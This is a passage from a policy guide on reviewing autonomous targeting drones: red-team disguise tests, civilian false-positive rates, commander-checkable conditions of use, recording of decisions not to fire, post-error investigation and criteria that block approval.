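| | Military trucks attacked, out of 100 | Civilian tankers attacked, out of 100 | Share of attacks that are wrong with 5 military trucks and 100 civilian tankers |
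|---|---|---|---|
| Original software, no disguise | 60 | 4 | 57% |
| Original software, dairy disguise | 15 | 4 | 84% |
| Retrained software, dairy disguise | 50 | 20 | 89% |
| Retrained software, new disguise | 15 | 20 | 96% |

The developers could truthfully report that retraining more than tripled the number of disguised trucks the drone attacked. But it also made the drone five times as likely to attack a civilian tanker, because the software learned to treat dairy tankers as suspicious. When the opposing team changes its disguise, the retraining no longer helps the drone find the trucks, but dairy tankers are still in danger.

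Testers should therefore keep some disguises secret from the developers until the last round, and give the opposing team a realistic budget and enough time. A rushed test with few materials will reveal little about how the weapon would perform against an enemy that has a year to prepare. The opposing team should also try to trick the weapon into attacking civilian objects.

### Conditions of use

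A weapon that passes these tests still needs written conditions that a commander can check before launch. A condition such as "Use only where the risk to civilians is low" is too vague to help an officer who has ten minutes to decide.

The test results can provide a more definite limit on civilian traffic. The fuel-truck drone attacks 60 per cent of military trucks and 4 per cent of civilian tankers. If the reviewer decides that no more than 1 attack in 10 may be wrong, the road can have at most 5 civilian tankers for every 3 military trucks. If the limit is 1 in 100, it can have at most 3 civilian tankers for every 20 military trucks. An officer can compare these ratios with a recent traffic count, using the highest plausible estimate of civilian tankers per military truck.

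On a road with 5 military trucks and 100 civilian tankers, the drone is far from meeting either limit. It would have to wait until nearly all the civilian tankers had left, perhaps during a curfew that reconnaissance showed people were obeying.

The conditions should also specify how old the traffic count may be, which weather and viewing angles the tests covered, the minimum attack threshold, the largest permitted warhead, and the longest flight. Each condition must be assigned to either a person or the drone to enforce. The drone can enforce the area and time limits if it can determine its position. Only people can know that a school has moved or a curfew has ended, so someone must be responsible for checking and have the authority to cancel the mission.

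A commander should be free to tighten these conditions but should not be able to relax them without outside approval. Commanders will face pressure to relax them, especially after several missions without a known mistake. Any exception should require a second signature from someone outside the unit and should be justified by a new calculation rather than a claim that the mission is urgent.

### Recording what the weapon leaves alone

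A drone that holds its fire normally leaves no evidence, whereas an attack usually leaves a crater, a wreck or a witness report. Investigators who look only at attacks therefore can't tell how many targets the drone failed to attack or how often it nearly attacked a civilian.

For each serious candidate for attack, the drone should record the images, the confidence scores, its position, the time, the software version and the reason it attacked or held fire. People should identify a random sample of these objects from the images and other information before seeing the software's classification.

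The near misses are especially valuable because they can reveal a growing risk to civilians before anyone discovers a mistaken strike. Suppose that in tests, 3 of every 100 civilian tankers scored between 0.85 and 0.90, just under the attack threshold. If 9 in 100 score in that range in the sample from real missions, the scores of civilian tankers have probably shifted upwards, and more of them may be passing the threshold. The armed force can then ground the drone.

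Drones that attack usually destroy their own records. Those that return have mostly held fire, so using only their records would make the weapon look more cautious than it is. The drone should therefore send its record before impact if it has a link. If it will be out of contact, the commander needs another way to see the result, such as a reconnaissance flight over the road. Otherwise, nobody will be able to check the error rate.

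Encrypting these records is sensible, because an enemy who recovers a drone could use them to work out its target profile. But the armed force has to keep the keys and let investigators outside the unit use them. Otherwise, the enemy may be the only party with a strong interest in finding out why the drone attacked.

### Revising the approval after an error

Suspending every weapon with the same software prevents repeats while investigators look for the cause. They should establish which kind of failure occurred, because fixing the wrong one can take months and leave the danger in place. If people chose an unlawful category of target, as seems likely in Zaporizhzhia, retraining the software won't help, and someone must change the target profile and find out who approved it. If the drone mistook a milk tanker for an army truck, the software or the conditions of use need to change. If it hit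 the house beside its target, the problem is in its guidance.

Investigators should also ask whether the approval anticipated such an error or relied on a bad estimate. Suppose the reviewer accepted the drone because its estimated chance of a wrongful attack was 1 in 500 per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in the first 500 flights is about 63 per cent, so one in that period would be unsurprising. The chance of one in the first 20 flights is only about 4 per cent, so if one happened that early, the estimate was probably too low.

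In both cases, later commanders can learn from the error, which the first commander could not. A commander who launches the same drone onto a similar road the next week, before anyone has explained the mistake, will find it much harder to call a second mistake reasonable.

Retraining the software on one kind of vehicle can make it worse at recognising others. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when a system changes, and the retest should cover all the common civilian vehicles, not just the case that went wrong. The approval should also expire on a fixed date, even if nobody has reported an error, because the vehicles used by the enemy and by civilians change over time.

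### Findings that should block approval

- The target profile covers things that civilians normally use, and nobody has a way to establish that the particular object is military.
- Operators can't limit the weapon's area, duration or targets, or the weapon may keep attacking after it loses track of its position.
- The tests provide no false positive rate for a civilian object that is common where the weapon will operate.
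- At the upper confidence limit for that rate and a pessimistic estimate of civilian traffic, the expected share or number of wrongful attacks is above the limit set in advance.
- The weapon becomes less selective as its fuel runs out, after it loses its radio link, or when it comes under fire.
- No team has tried to deceive the weapon, or the developers changed the software after the last such test.
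- The weapon leaves a live warhead among civilians when it abstains.
- Nobody will be able to reconstruct why the weapon attacked one object and left another alone.
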